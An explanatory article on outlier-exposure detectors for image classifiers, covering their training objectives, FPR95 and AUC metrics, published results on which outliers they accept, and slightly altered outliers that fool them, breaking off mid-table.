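# Outliers that outlier-exposure detectors accept as in-distribution

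## What an outlier-exposure detector does and what counts as a failure

Out-of-distribution detection means detecting when an input belongs to none of a classifier's classes. Such an input is an outlier, and any other input is in-distribution. One of the more effective approaches is to collect a large auxiliary set of outliers, called training outliers, and penalise the classifier for confident predictions on them. Classifiers trained this way are called outlier-exposure detectors. They reject most of the outliers that researchers have tried on them but accept some, occasionally with more confidence than they give to ordinary in-distribution inputs.

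### From classifier to detector

A standard classifier has no output that means "none of these". For an input $x$ and $K$ classes, the network computes one number per class, the logits $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The class probabilities always add up to one, so some class scores highest whatever the input. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the problem to the closed-world assumption that inputs in use will come from the same source as the training data. Their example is a food classifier that receives a selfie and labels it as some kind of food.

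A classifier rarely spreads its probability evenly on its own when the input is strange, partly because the exponential magnifies small differences: with ten classes, a logit that leads each of its rivals by 5 gets a probability of about 94%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that when a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise, its predicted digit had an average probability of 91%.

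*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition on a ReLU network, the top probability approaches 100% as an input is multiplied by larger and larger factors. ReLU networks are a very common type whose logits are piecewise linear functions of the input. As the factor grows, the scaled input eventually stays inside a single linear piece, where the gap between the largest logit and the rest widens without limit. Pixel values have an upper bound, so the theorem does not directly cover photographs, but it does rule out any general tendency of such networks to give low-confidence predictions far from their training data.

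The top probability is still useful as a confidence score, $s(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$, which is how Hendrycks and Gimpel used it. The classifier becomes a detector when it accepts an input as in-distribution if $s(x) > \tau$, for some threshold $\tau$, and rejects it otherwise. This only requires in-distribution inputs to tend to score higher than outliers. In the digit experiment, a randomly drawn digit scored higher than a randomly drawn noise image about 90% of the time, even though the noise also scored high.

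The margin can be thin, though. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks. One CIFAR-10 photograph scored 1.0, and a picture from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, scored 0.99.

### The OE objective

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained the classifier to widen that margin. Their method, OE, minimises a sum of two terms:

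$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on labelled in-distribution data, which is small when the correct class gets a high probability. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction on a training outlier $x'$, which is smallest when every class gets a probability of exactly $1/K$. With ten classes, a uniform prediction gives a second-term loss of $\log 10$, about 2.30. A prediction of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the other nine gives a loss of about 4.15, so training pushes the network away from it. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms; Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

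In most of its image experiments, "Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" fine-tuned an already trained classifier for ten more passes over the data. For the CIFAR classifiers, the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, with the pictures that also appear in CIFAR removed. Fine-tuning raised the CIFAR-10 error rate only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%.

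Neither loss term constrains the network's scores on inputs outside the two training sets. The network can only give low scores to a new sort of outlier by generalising, which depends on the features it learns from the training outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as training outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. Real, varied images worked much better, and 50,000 of them worked almost as well as the larger sample.

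### Close relatives of OE

Several other methods also use training outliers and differ mainly in how they penalise confidence on them.

- **CEDA** (Confidence Enhancing Data Augmentation), which Hein and colleagues proposed at about the same time as OE, penalises the highest log-probability, $\max_k \log p_k(x')$, and originally used noise images as training outliers.
- **A background class** is an extra class, number $K+1$, that serves as the label of every training outlier. Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, threshold the probability of that class, so the confidence score is one minus it.
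- **A binary discriminator** estimates the probability that an input is in-distribution rather than a training outlier. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train one jointly with the classifier, so that the two share every layer except the last.
- **Energy fine-tuning**, from Liu and colleagues, uses the score $\log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$, the negative of a quantity called the energy, and pushes it above one margin for in-distribution inputs and below another for training outliers.

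The energy score keeps information that softmax discards. The two pictures that scored 1.0 and 0.99 under softmax scored 11.19 and 7.11 on this scale, even before any fine-tuning.

CEDA and OE are nearly interchangeable. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, note that both penalties are lowest at the uniform distribution and that the difference is typically minor in practice. Reports on the background class conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues found it less competitive than OE, while Thulasidasan and colleagues reported better results than OE's on almost every test. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used the same network and training set-up for all the methods, most of the differences shrank. This fits their proof that several of these methods have the same ideal ranking of inputs. It is therefore reasonable to treat the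 methods as one family when asking what they fail on.

Researchers are still developing outlier-exposure methods. *AOE* (2026) replaces the uniform target with a softened version of the classifier's own prediction, to keep information about which known classes an outlier resembles. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) includes both OE and an explicit outlier class in a comparison on plant-disease images. The explicit class serves as a rough upper bound for cases where the outliers are known in advance. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (November 2026) also extends OE.

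### FPR95 and AUC

FPR95 is the share of outliers whose confidence scores lie above a threshold set so that 95% of in-distribution test inputs score above it. AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random outlier, with ties counting half. An AUC of 50% is chance, and 100% is perfect separation.

Suppose a test has 1,000 in-distribution inputs and 1,000 outliers. Detector A scores 990 of the outliers below every in-distribution input and the other ten at 0.999, above every in-distribution input. Its AUC of 99% and FPR95 of 1% look excellent, but it accepts ten outliers with near-certainty. Any threshold that rejects those ten also rejects every in-distribution input.

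Detector B scores all 1,000 outliers just above the ten lowest-scoring in-distribution inputs and below the other 990. Its AUC is also 99%, but its FPR95 is zero because a threshold that rejects the lowest 50 in-distribution inputs also rejects every outlier. So AUC cannot distinguish a detector with a few severe errors from one with many harmless ones. FPR95 does distinguish these two, but it doesn't measure how far above the threshold an accepted outlier scores.

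Detectors like detector A exist in practice. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested OE with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN house numbers as the outliers. The AUC was 99.7%, but the highest-scoring house number outscored about 44% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so a threshold high enough to reject it would reject those images too. Another detector in the comparison used distances in the network's internal features instead of softmax probabilities. Its AUC was 99.3%, but its highest-scoring house number outscored more than 99% of the CIFAR-10 images.

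In the older literature, Hendrycks and colleagues use the name FPR95 for the reverse quantity, the share of in-distribution inputs that raise a false alarm when the threshold catches 95% of outliers. Their FPR95 figures therefore can't be compared with those in other papers, although their AUCs can.

### What OE improved in 2018

Hendrycks and colleagues compared how well the highest class probability detects outliers before and after OE, on five image datasets and three text datasets. Each AUC below is an average over eight to ten sets of test outliers, none of which appeared in training.

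| In-distribution data | Training outliers | AUC without OE | AUC with OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 80 Million Tiny Images | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | ImageNet-22K | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | 66.5% | 90.6% |
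| 20 Newsgroups (posts by topic) | WikiText-2 | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC (types of question) | WikiText-2 | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST (film reviews) | WikiText-2 | 61.6% | 89.3% |

Outlier exposure improved detection of some outliers quite unlike those used in training. The house-number classifier's training outliers were all natural photographs, yet its AUC against icons and emojis rose from 96.4% to 99.8%.

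The averages somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the image tests include easy material such as random noise and computer-drawn blobs. Against CIFAR-10 photographs, the CIFAR-100 classifier improved only from 75.4% to 75.7%. The Places365 classifier, which sorts scenes into 365 categories, went from 61.5% to 63.1% on pictures from 69 scene categories outside its list. In both cases the outliers look a lot like the in-distribution data. However, resemblance may not explain every failure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that outlier exposure helped a CIFAR-10 classifier on most tests with new classes but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look nothing like natural photographs.

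Liu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with FPR95 in its usual sense, on six sets of outliers. The plain classifier accepted 51.0% of the outliers on average, the OE classifier 8.5%, and their own energy-tuned classifier 3.3%. But the OE classifier still accepted 19.1% of the scene photographs from Places365, which were not chosen or altered to fool it.

### What counts as a failure

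An outlier-exposure detector is trained to give outliers low scores. It fails when an outlier that was not in its training data scores above its threshold. We call such an input an accepted outlier.

Yang and colleagues define the detector's task, for most purposes, as catching inputs whose labels do not overlap with those of the training data. A classifier with a dog class should therefore accept a dog drawn in an unfamiliar style. (*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% on inputs of known classes with a changed appearance.) The definition also means that a high score is not an error when a picture from a supposed outlier collection shows a known class.

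A deliberately altered input counts as a failure here only if it is an outlier that the detector accepts. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, separate alterations that make a classifier choose the wrong class from alterations that get an input past the detector. If changing a few pixels makes the classifier mistake a dog for a truck, that is a classification error. Altering a dog until the detector rejects it is an attack on the detector, but it makes the detector reject an in-distribution input rather than accept an outlier.

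### How researchers find accepted outliers

The simplest way to get outliers that the detector accepts is to select them from existing pictures. A researcher runs the detector over the pictures and keeps those that score high, or picks a whole dataset that seems likely to be difficult. The pictures are unaltered, so each one the detector accepts is an error that could occur in ordinary use. The number found doesn't show how often such errors would occur, because it depends on how hard the researcher looked.

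A second way is to alter a given outlier within a fixed limit to raise its score. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein started from a CIFAR-100 picture of a chimpanzee, to which a CIFAR-10 classifier with OE correctly gave low confidence. They then searched for the change that would most raise the classifier's confidence, altering each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The resulting change is hardly visible, but it made the classifier overconfident. This is little evidence of how often such pictures arise naturally, but it shows that a detector can give one outlier a low score and a nearly identical one a high score. The AUC after a search of this kind on every outlier is called the adversarial AUC.

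Researchers can also generate outliers from scratch. Yoon and colleagues trained an image generator on house numbers, so that each point in a 64-dimensional space of codes yields a new house-number image. They then searched that space for the image with the highest confidence score. This search can change an image by much more than 0.01 per pixel. The results should still look like house numbers, but that depends on the quality of the generator, which researchers have to check by eye.

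### Two senses of "shared"

Suppose two detectors each accept 50 of the same 1,000 outliers. They share a failure rate, but they may accept the same 50 outliers or have none in common. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to have two or three accepted outliers in common.

If two detectors fail on different inputs, a system that accepts an input only when both detectors accept it would stop nearly all of the outliers, but it would also reject more in-distribution inputs. The second detector would catch almost no additional outliers if both fail on the same inputs. Shared failures would also suggest a common cause, perhaps in the training outliers or in the features that the networks learn.

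FPR95 and AUC are evidence only for the first sense. Two detectors with an FPR95 of 5% on the same test set could accept all, some or none of the same outliers. Tests that run a separate search against each detector reveal even less about overlap, because each detector is tested on different outliers. Evidence for the second sense requires scoring the same inputs with several detectors. These tests can either count the outliers that all the detectors accept or measure transfer, which is whether an outlier found using one detector is also accepted by another. Transfer can be one-directional. A weak detector may accept every outlier that a strong one accepts, while the strong one rejects most of those the weak one accepts.

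## Unaltered images that outlier-trained detectors accept

Outlier-exposure detectors accept many ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things when they resemble the in-distribution photographs. The most useful measurements come from a 2022 comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues, who also worked out the score each objective would produce under ideal conditions. Those scores help explain where the detectors fail.

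### Several detectors, one set of training outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained OE, a background class and a binary discriminator with the same network architecture, schedule and image augmentation. Energy differed in part, because they fine-tuned a finished classifier for ten passes over the data, whereas they trained the other detectors for a hundred. All the detectors used the same training outliers, about nine million pictures from the public OpenImages collection, shrunk to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels. Most earlier work had used 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew after other researchers found offensive pictures in it.

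With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the seven sets of test outliers were CIFAR-100, Tiny Images, SVHN house numbers, celebrity faces (CelebA), classrooms (from the LSUN scene collection) and two kinds of computer-generated noise. No detector had seen any of these sets in training. The table gives FPR95, the share of outliers accepted. In the last column, CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 is the outlier set.

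| Detector | Mean of seven sets | CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | SVHN | CIFAR-10 shown to a CIFAR-100 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 53.0% | 60.4% | 53.4% | 47.9% | 80.6% |
| OE | 15.2% | 54.1% | 42.3% | 9.6% | 84.6% |
| Energy | 18.6% | 65.6% | 54.0% | 10.4% | 92.8% |
| Background class, one minus its probability | 18.8% | 72.0% | 56.4% | 2.4% | 93.9% |
| Background class, top known-class probability | 16.5% | 55.2% | 44.6% | 7.5% | 84.5% |
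| Shared discriminator alone | 19.6% | 77.5% | 53.9% | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| Shared discriminator times classifier | 16.0% | 58.8% | 42.8% | 8.6% | 82.7% |

Outlier exposure (OE) cut the mean acceptance rate across the outlier sets from 53.0% to 15.2%. It accepted none of the noise images and none of the 300 classroom images, half of which the plain classifier accepted. But it accepted 54% of CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 and Tiny Images together account for about nine tenths of OE's 15.2% mean, so the mean depends mostly on how many easy sets the test includes.

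Outlier training helped very little on CIFAR-100. OE's AUC was 90.0%, against 89.6% for the plain classifier, which was trained without outliers. Energy, the discriminator and the usual background-class score all accepted more CIFAR-100 images than the plain classifier did. Chance alone doesn't explain the differences between detectors. Over five training runs, OE accepted an average of 54.4% of CIFAR-100 images, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the discriminator accepted 77.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

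Results were worse in the reversed test. A score that ignored the image would have an FPR95 of 95%, because a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images would also accept 95% of all other images. The discriminator did no better, with an FPR95 of 95.3% and an AUC of 47.8%, slightly below chance. OE accepted 84.6% of the CIFAR-10 images, and the plain classifier accepted 80.6%. Their AUCs were almost equal (76.0% and 76.1%), and the plain classifier's result comes from one run, so the evidence that OE did not help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

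A larger penalty for confidence on outliers made OE better at rejecting the kind of outlier it had trained on but, if anything, slightly worse at rejecting the hard kind. When Bitterwolf and colleagues raised the weight $\lambda$ on the outlier term from 0.1 to 2, the share of new OpenImages pictures that OE accepted fell from 12.6% to 1.7%, while the share of CIFAR-100 images it accepted rose from 48.4% to 56.0%. These results count against the idea that OE accepts hard outliers because training penalised confidence on outliers too weakly.

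OE also accepts outliers when the images are larger, but the rate varies widely. In another experiment by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the classifier sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad groups of animals, and the rest of ImageNet supplied the training outliers. OE accepted less than 1% of aircraft and cars but 21.1% of flowers. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports a much harder case, with 100 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and 800 others as training outliers. OE accepted 69.2% of the test outliers on average. The paper's own method, RecOE, accepted 63.6%, but its AUC was five points lower.

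Changing the training target also helps little with outliers close to the in-distribution classes. *AOE* reports that its softened target lowered FPR95 by 9.11% relative to OE on outliers far from the classes of CIFAR-100, but by only 0.64% on outliers close to them.

### What each objective rewards

Let $p(x\mid i)$ be the density of in-distribution images at the point $x$, meaning roughly how common images like $x$ are among them, and let $p(x\mid o)$ be the density of training outliers. Let $p(i)$ and $p(o)$ be the weights that training gives to the two sources. The probability that $x$ came from the in-distribution source is then

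$$p(i\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid i)\,p(i)}{p(x\mid i)\,p(i)+p(x\mid o)\,p(o)}$$

A binary discriminator minimises its expected loss by outputting $p(i\mid x)$, the probability that image $x$ is in-distribution. A classifier with a background class ideally assigns that class probability $1-p(i\mid x)$, so one minus this probability gives the same score. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that the ideal energy score is an increasing function of $p(i\mid x)$, so it ranks images in the same order.

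OE's optimum also depends on the classes. At a given $x$, the OE loss asks for the correct class label with weight $p(i\mid x)$ and for the uniform distribution with weight $1-p(i\mid x)$, if $\lambda$ equals $p(o)/p(i)$. A cross-entropy loss with mixed targets is lowest when the prediction equals the mixture. The ideal prediction for class $k$ is therefore

$$p_k(x)=p(i\mid x)\,p(k\mid x,i)+\frac{1-p(i\mid x)}{K}$$

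Here $p(k\mid x,i)$ is the probability of class $k$ for an in-distribution image at $x$. Write $m(x)$ for the largest of these class probabilities. Taking the top class and rearranging gives the ideal OE score:

$$s_{\text{OE}}(x)=p(i\mid x)\left[m(x)-\frac{1}{K}\right]+\frac{1}{K}$$

None of these formulas includes the density of the test outliers. Suppose $K=10$, the two sources have equal weight, and $x$ is a photograph of a wolf. Neither training set contains wolves, but this one looks rather like the in-distribution dogs, and the in-distribution density at $x$ is nine times the density of the training outliers. The discriminator's score for the wolf is then $p(i\mid x)=9/(9+1)=0.9$. The score would be the same even if images like this were extremely rare in both sources, because only the ratio of the densities matters.

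OE's score for the wolf depends on how clearly it falls into one of the known classes. If an in-distribution image at that point would certainly be a dog, $m(x)=1$ and the score is $0.9\times 0.9+0.1=0.91$. If the best class has a probability of 0.5, the score is 0.46. If all ten classes are equally likely, it is 0.10, the lowest possible. With a threshold of 0.8, OE would accept the wolf only in the first case, while the discriminator would accept it in all three.

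Better training outliers could change the first factor. If they made the outlier density at $x$ nine times the in-distribution density, $p(i\mid x)$ would fall to 0.1 and OE's score could not exceed 0.19. But adding more outliers of a kind that never occurs near $x$ would not lower the wolf's score.

### Comparing the formulas with the results

With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, OE had an AUC of 90.0%. The three detectors that share the ideal score $p(i\mid x)$ did worse, with 76.9% for energy, 79.6% for the background-class probability and 68.3% for the discriminator. When Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the OE formula to the outputs of the background-class network and the shared discriminator, the AUCs reached 90.5% and 89.8%. So most of the difference on this test seems to come from the class factor $m(x)$, with OE's own training procedure adding little.

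The density ratio probably favours CIFAR-100 because both CIFAR sets are subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, while the training outliers came from OpenImages. The two sources could differ in ways unrelated to what the pictures show. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that if they shrank the outliers with a different resizing method, detectors learned to separate the training sets perfectly and then failed on new outliers. They avoided that mismatch, but subtler ones may have remained. A discriminator trained separately from the classifier accepted 83.8% of CIFAR-100 but none of the 10,000 new OpenImages pictures.

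With Tiny Images as the training outliers, the same family of detectors accepted only 24% to 30% of CIFAR-100. The density ratio would predict this drop, although some of these detectors were other researchers' published models and the training recipe also differed. The change made much less difference in the reversed test, where OE still accepted 79.8% of CIFAR-10 and energy 84.3%, close to the plain classifier's 82.0%.

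The class factor may explain why the reversed test is so difficult. A CIFAR-100 classifier gets about 23% of its test images wrong, so it presumably gives many in-distribution images a low top probability. An image that is plainly in-distribution, with $p(i\mid x)=1$, but whose best class has a probability of 0.3 gets an OE score of only 0.3. If more than 5% of in-distribution images score that low, the threshold must be below 0.3 to accept 95% of them. An outlier with $p(i\mid x)=0.5$ and $m(x)=0.6$ is then accepted with a score of about 0.305, even though a discriminator would rank it well below the in-distribution image.

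On house numbers, the class factor hurts detection more than it helps. The CIFAR-100 discriminator accepted 10.8% of them, while OE accepted 47.4%. House numbers look unlike CIFAR photographs, so $p(i\mid x)$ is enough to identify them, and multiplying it by an uncertain class probability only makes the ranking less accurate. OE and the discriminator therefore have somewhat different weaknesses, although they share the hard case.

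### A failure on the training outliers themselves

Bitterwolf and colleagues also describe a hypothetical task in which even a perfectly trained OE detector could not reject its own training outliers. The classifier must name the country that issued a one-euro coin from a photograph of one side. Each country has its own design on the national side, but the common side is the same for all countries. For each country, half the training photographs show the national side and half show the common side. The training outliers are poker chips.

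A photograph of the common side contains no information about the country, so the ideal prediction is $1/K$ for each of the $K$ countries. OE also trains the detector to predict $1/K$ for each country on every poker chip. In the formula, $m(x)-1/K$ is zero for the common side and $p(i\mid x)$ is zero for the chips, so the score is $1/K$ in both cases. The score therefore cannot distinguish uncertainty about the country from the absence of a coin.

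No threshold can separate the common sides from the poker chips. To accept 95% of the coins, the detector must accept common sides, and it then accepts every chip too, so FPR95 is 100%. The AUC is 75% because the national sides score higher than all the chips and the common sides tie with the chips.

A discriminator would separate coins from chips, since it gives coins a score near 1 and chips a score near 0. A background-class network that uses its top known-class probability as the score would also separate them, since that probability would be $1/K$ for a common side and zero for a chip. Neither detector shares OE's failure, even though the same network could learn the same classes from the same pictures. The example is extreme, but in-distribution images with ambiguous labels are common enough, and OE gives all of them lower scores.

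### How much the ideal scores can explain

These results apply to optimal solutions, and a trained network may not be close to one. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that convergence to the optimum can be infinitely slow and that the methods can have their own biases. Two networks could also fit the training images equally well but extrapolate differently to an image of a wolf.

In theory, a model that estimates the density of in-distribution images ranks inputs exactly as an ideal discriminator between those images and uniform noise would. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared such a discriminator with a variational autoencoder, a kind of generative model, both trained on CIFAR-10. Both rejected uniform noise perfectly, but the theoretical equivalence was a poor guide to how they would treat real photographs. The discriminator's AUC was 71.2% on house numbers and 34.7% on classrooms, while the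 autoencoder's was 21.0% and 83.0%.

Detectors trained on natural outliers behave much more uniformly than that, but they don't fully agree either. If energy, the background class and the discriminator had all reached their shared optimum, they would have ranked the CIFAR-100 images identically and had the same AUC, but their AUCs ranged from 68% to 80%. Nobody has measured the densities of natural images that the formulas need, so the nine-to-one ratio in the wolf example is only illustrative. The formulas are best treated as a description of what the training rewards. They explain why a detector that rejects the training outliers well may still accept a wolf, but they can't be used to predict which wolves a given network will accept.

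### Letters shown to digit classifiers

A 2020 experiment by Bitterwolf and colleagues suits the formula better, because the density ratio should be enormous. They trained classifiers on MNIST digits, with Tiny Images as the training outliers, and tested them on 20,800 handwritten letters from EMNIST. Handwritten letters look far more like handwritten digits than like photographs, so $p(i\mid x)$ should be close to 1 for nearly every letter. The OE score should then reduce to $m(x)$, which is what an ordinary classifier estimates, so OE should treat letters much as a plain classifier does.

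It did, at least in its confidence. The table gives its average top probability on letters and digits, alongside those of two detectors designed to withstand altered outliers. ACET alters each training outlier to raise its score, then penalises the raised score. GOOD100 pushes down a proven upper limit on the scores of all slightly altered versions of each outlier.

| Detector | AUC, digits against letters | Mean confidence on letters | Mean confidence on digits |
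|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 88.0% | 91.5% | 99.7% |
| CEDA | 92.6% | 88.3% | 99.7% |
| OE | 92.7% | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| ACET | 95.9% | 75.0% | 99.6% |
| GOOD100 | 99.0% | 27.1% | 98.4% |

OE lowered the mean confidence on letters by less than four points. The outlier training did work on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, which resemble the training outliers, lowering mean confidence from 77.2% to 10.1%, almost the minimum for ten classes.

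OE can have an AUC of 92.7% despite a mean confidence of 87.9% on letters because most digits score very near 100%. A threshold set from the digits' scores can therefore reject many of these letters. But someone who takes the probability at face value and treats anything above 50% as a digit would accept at least 76% of the letters, because the mean could not otherwise reach 87.9% when no confidence exceeds 100%.

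Two other sets of characters help check this explanation. OE raised the AUC from 91.9% to 99.9% on letters A to J from printed fonts, but only from 97.9% to 98.5% on hand-drawn characters from twenty alphabets, where there was less room for improvement. How hard an outlier is to detect seems to depend more on whether it is handwritten than on whether it is a letter, though the two sets differ in other ways too.

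GOOD100 was trained with the same outlier photographs, yet its mean confidence on letters was only 27.1%. So the OE result does not show that a digit classifier must see letters in training to reject them. Some confidence on letters is also justified, because a handwritten l can be indistinguishable from a 1.

### How many of the same images?

The 2022 comparison tested every detector on the same 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, so we can bound how many images any two detectors both accepted. If two detectors accept shares $a$ and $b$ of the images, the share that both accept is at least $a+b-1$ (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of $a$ and $b$. If their decisions were independent, it would be about $ab$.

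| Pair of detectors and outliers | Smallest possible overlap | Overlap if unrelated | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE and discriminator, CIFAR-100 outliers | 31.6% | 41.9% | 54.1% |
| OE and background class (top known-class probability), CIFAR-100 outliers | 9.2% | 29.8% | 54.1% |
| OE and discriminator, CIFAR-10 outliers | 79.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |

OE accepts about 54% of the images and the discriminator accepts 78%, so the two must overlap on at least about 32% of the images. OE and the background class have almost the same acceptance rate, about 54% and 55%, but they need only overlap on about 9%. Detectors with high acceptance rates must accept some of the same images, whatever the reasons for their errors.

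With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the shares of images rejected by OE, energy, the background-class probability and the discriminator add up to 131%, so it is possible that every image is rejected by at least one of them. In the reversed test the shares add up to only 33%, so at least two thirds of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images must get past all four. Combining these detectors therefore could not solve the reversed test. This overlap is still no evidence of a common cause, because four unrelated detectors that each accepted nearly everything would overlap just as heavily.

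To look for a common cause, researchers can ask whether the detectors agree more often than chance would predict. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency for comparing classifiers. It starts with $c_{\text{obs}}$, the share of inputs on which two systems are both right or both wrong. Chance agreement is $c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares each system gets right. The measure is then

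$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A $\kappa$ of 0 means that the two systems agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same inputs. For OE and the discriminator on CIFAR-100, $p_1$ is about 0.46 and $p_2$ about 0.23, so chance agreement is 0.52. The published rates allow any $\kappa$ from −0.43, where the errors overlap as little as possible, to 0.51, where they overlap as much as possible.

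Even if the discriminator accepted every image that OE accepted, $\kappa$ would be only 0.51, because the discriminator accepts many more images than OE does. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that $\kappa$ cannot be high when two systems differ substantially in accuracy. When detectors have unequal acceptance rates, the share of one detector's accepted outliers that the other also accepts is probably easier to interpret than $\kappa$.

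Related experiments give some reason to expect that detectors, at least those built on similar networks, accept more of the same outliers than chance would predict. Geirhos and colleagues found that the errors of sixteen standard image classifiers were more consistent with one another than people's errors were, though detection errors might behave differently from classification errors. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that different detectors for CIFAR-10 arranged whole sets of outliers in very similar positions, with altered CIFAR pictures scoring closer to the in-distribution images than butterflies or handwritten digits did. Because this result concerns whole sets, it doesn't show whether the detectors accept the same individual images.

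Detectors agree less reliably on individual images. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) plots three scores for texture images, shows that the scores are not closely correlated, and uses their disagreement to build a better combined detector. The three scores were chosen to illustrate this point, and all are applied to an already trained classifier without outlier training. The detectors in the 2022 comparison share much more, including their architecture and training outliers, so the images they accept probably overlap more than they would by chance. This may not hold for detectors of a different design, since Yoon and colleagues found that OE and CSI, a detector trained without outliers, each caught the other's worst cases.

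## Slightly altered outliers and the detectors built to resist them

An outlier-exposure detector that rejects a picture may accept a nearly identical copy of it. In tests on CIFAR-10 classifiers with outlier exposure, researchers found an accepted copy of almost every outlier they tried. Several detectors are designed to resist such small changes, but some lost most of their apparent resistance when other researchers searched harder for accepted copies. Later detectors' guarantees are still too weak to keep altered outliers below the usual threshold.

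### Measuring the worst case

The test lets each pixel value of an outlier $z$ change by at most $\epsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and records the highest confidence score within that limit:

$$s_\epsilon(z)=\max_{\|z'-z\|_\infty\le\epsilon}s(z')$$

The norm $\|z'-z\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. In 2020, Bitterwolf and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.01 for CIFAR-10. Image files usually store each value in steps of 1/255, so this limit is about two and a half steps. The worst-case AUC is the probability $P(s(x)>s_\epsilon(z))$ that a random, unaltered in-distribution image $x$ outscores the worst version of a random outlier $z$.

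Nobody can compute $s_\epsilon(z)$ by trying every version. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 pixel values, and even if each could only move by whole steps, there would be more than $10^{2147}$ pictures to score. Researchers therefore approach the maximum from both sides. A search produces an altered picture, whose score the true maximum must at least equal. A mathematical bound gives a number that no altered version can exceed. The adversarial AUC uses the scores that the search found and the guaranteed AUC uses the bounds, so

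$$\text{guaranteed AUC}\;\le\;\text{worst-case AUC}\;\le\;\text{adversarial AUC}$$

A low adversarial AUC proves that the detector fails, because the search has produced high-scoring pictures, but a high AUC doesn't prove that it is robust, since a better search might still find some. Most searches follow the slope of the score uphill, and outlier-exposure training tends to flatten the score around outliers. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If every unit in some layer does this, a tiny change to the picture has no effect on the score, and the search has no slope to follow. A slightly larger change, still within the limit, may produce a high score.

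A guaranteed AUC of zero is equally inconclusive, since the bound may be loose. Detectors trained without such bounds in mind usually get zero.

### How far OE falls

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that barely visible alterations fool OE across whole test sets, as one did with the chimpanzee. The table gives the AUC before and after alteration, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and Tiny Images as the training outliers. CCU combines outlier exposure with estimates of how common an input is among in-distribution images and among outliers.

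| Detector | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, altered | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, altered | Classrooms, unaltered | Classrooms, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 84.3% | 13.0% | 87.7% | 10.6% | 88.9% | 13.6% |
| CEDA | 91.8% | 31.9% | 97.9% | 25.7% | 98.9% | 53.9% |
| OE | 92.4% | 11.0% | 97.6% | 3.7% | 98.9% | 20.0% |
| CCU | 93.0% | 23.3% | 97.1% | 14.8% | 99.3% | 38.2% |
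| ACET | 90.7% | 74.5% | 96.6% | 88.0% | 98.3% | 91.2% |

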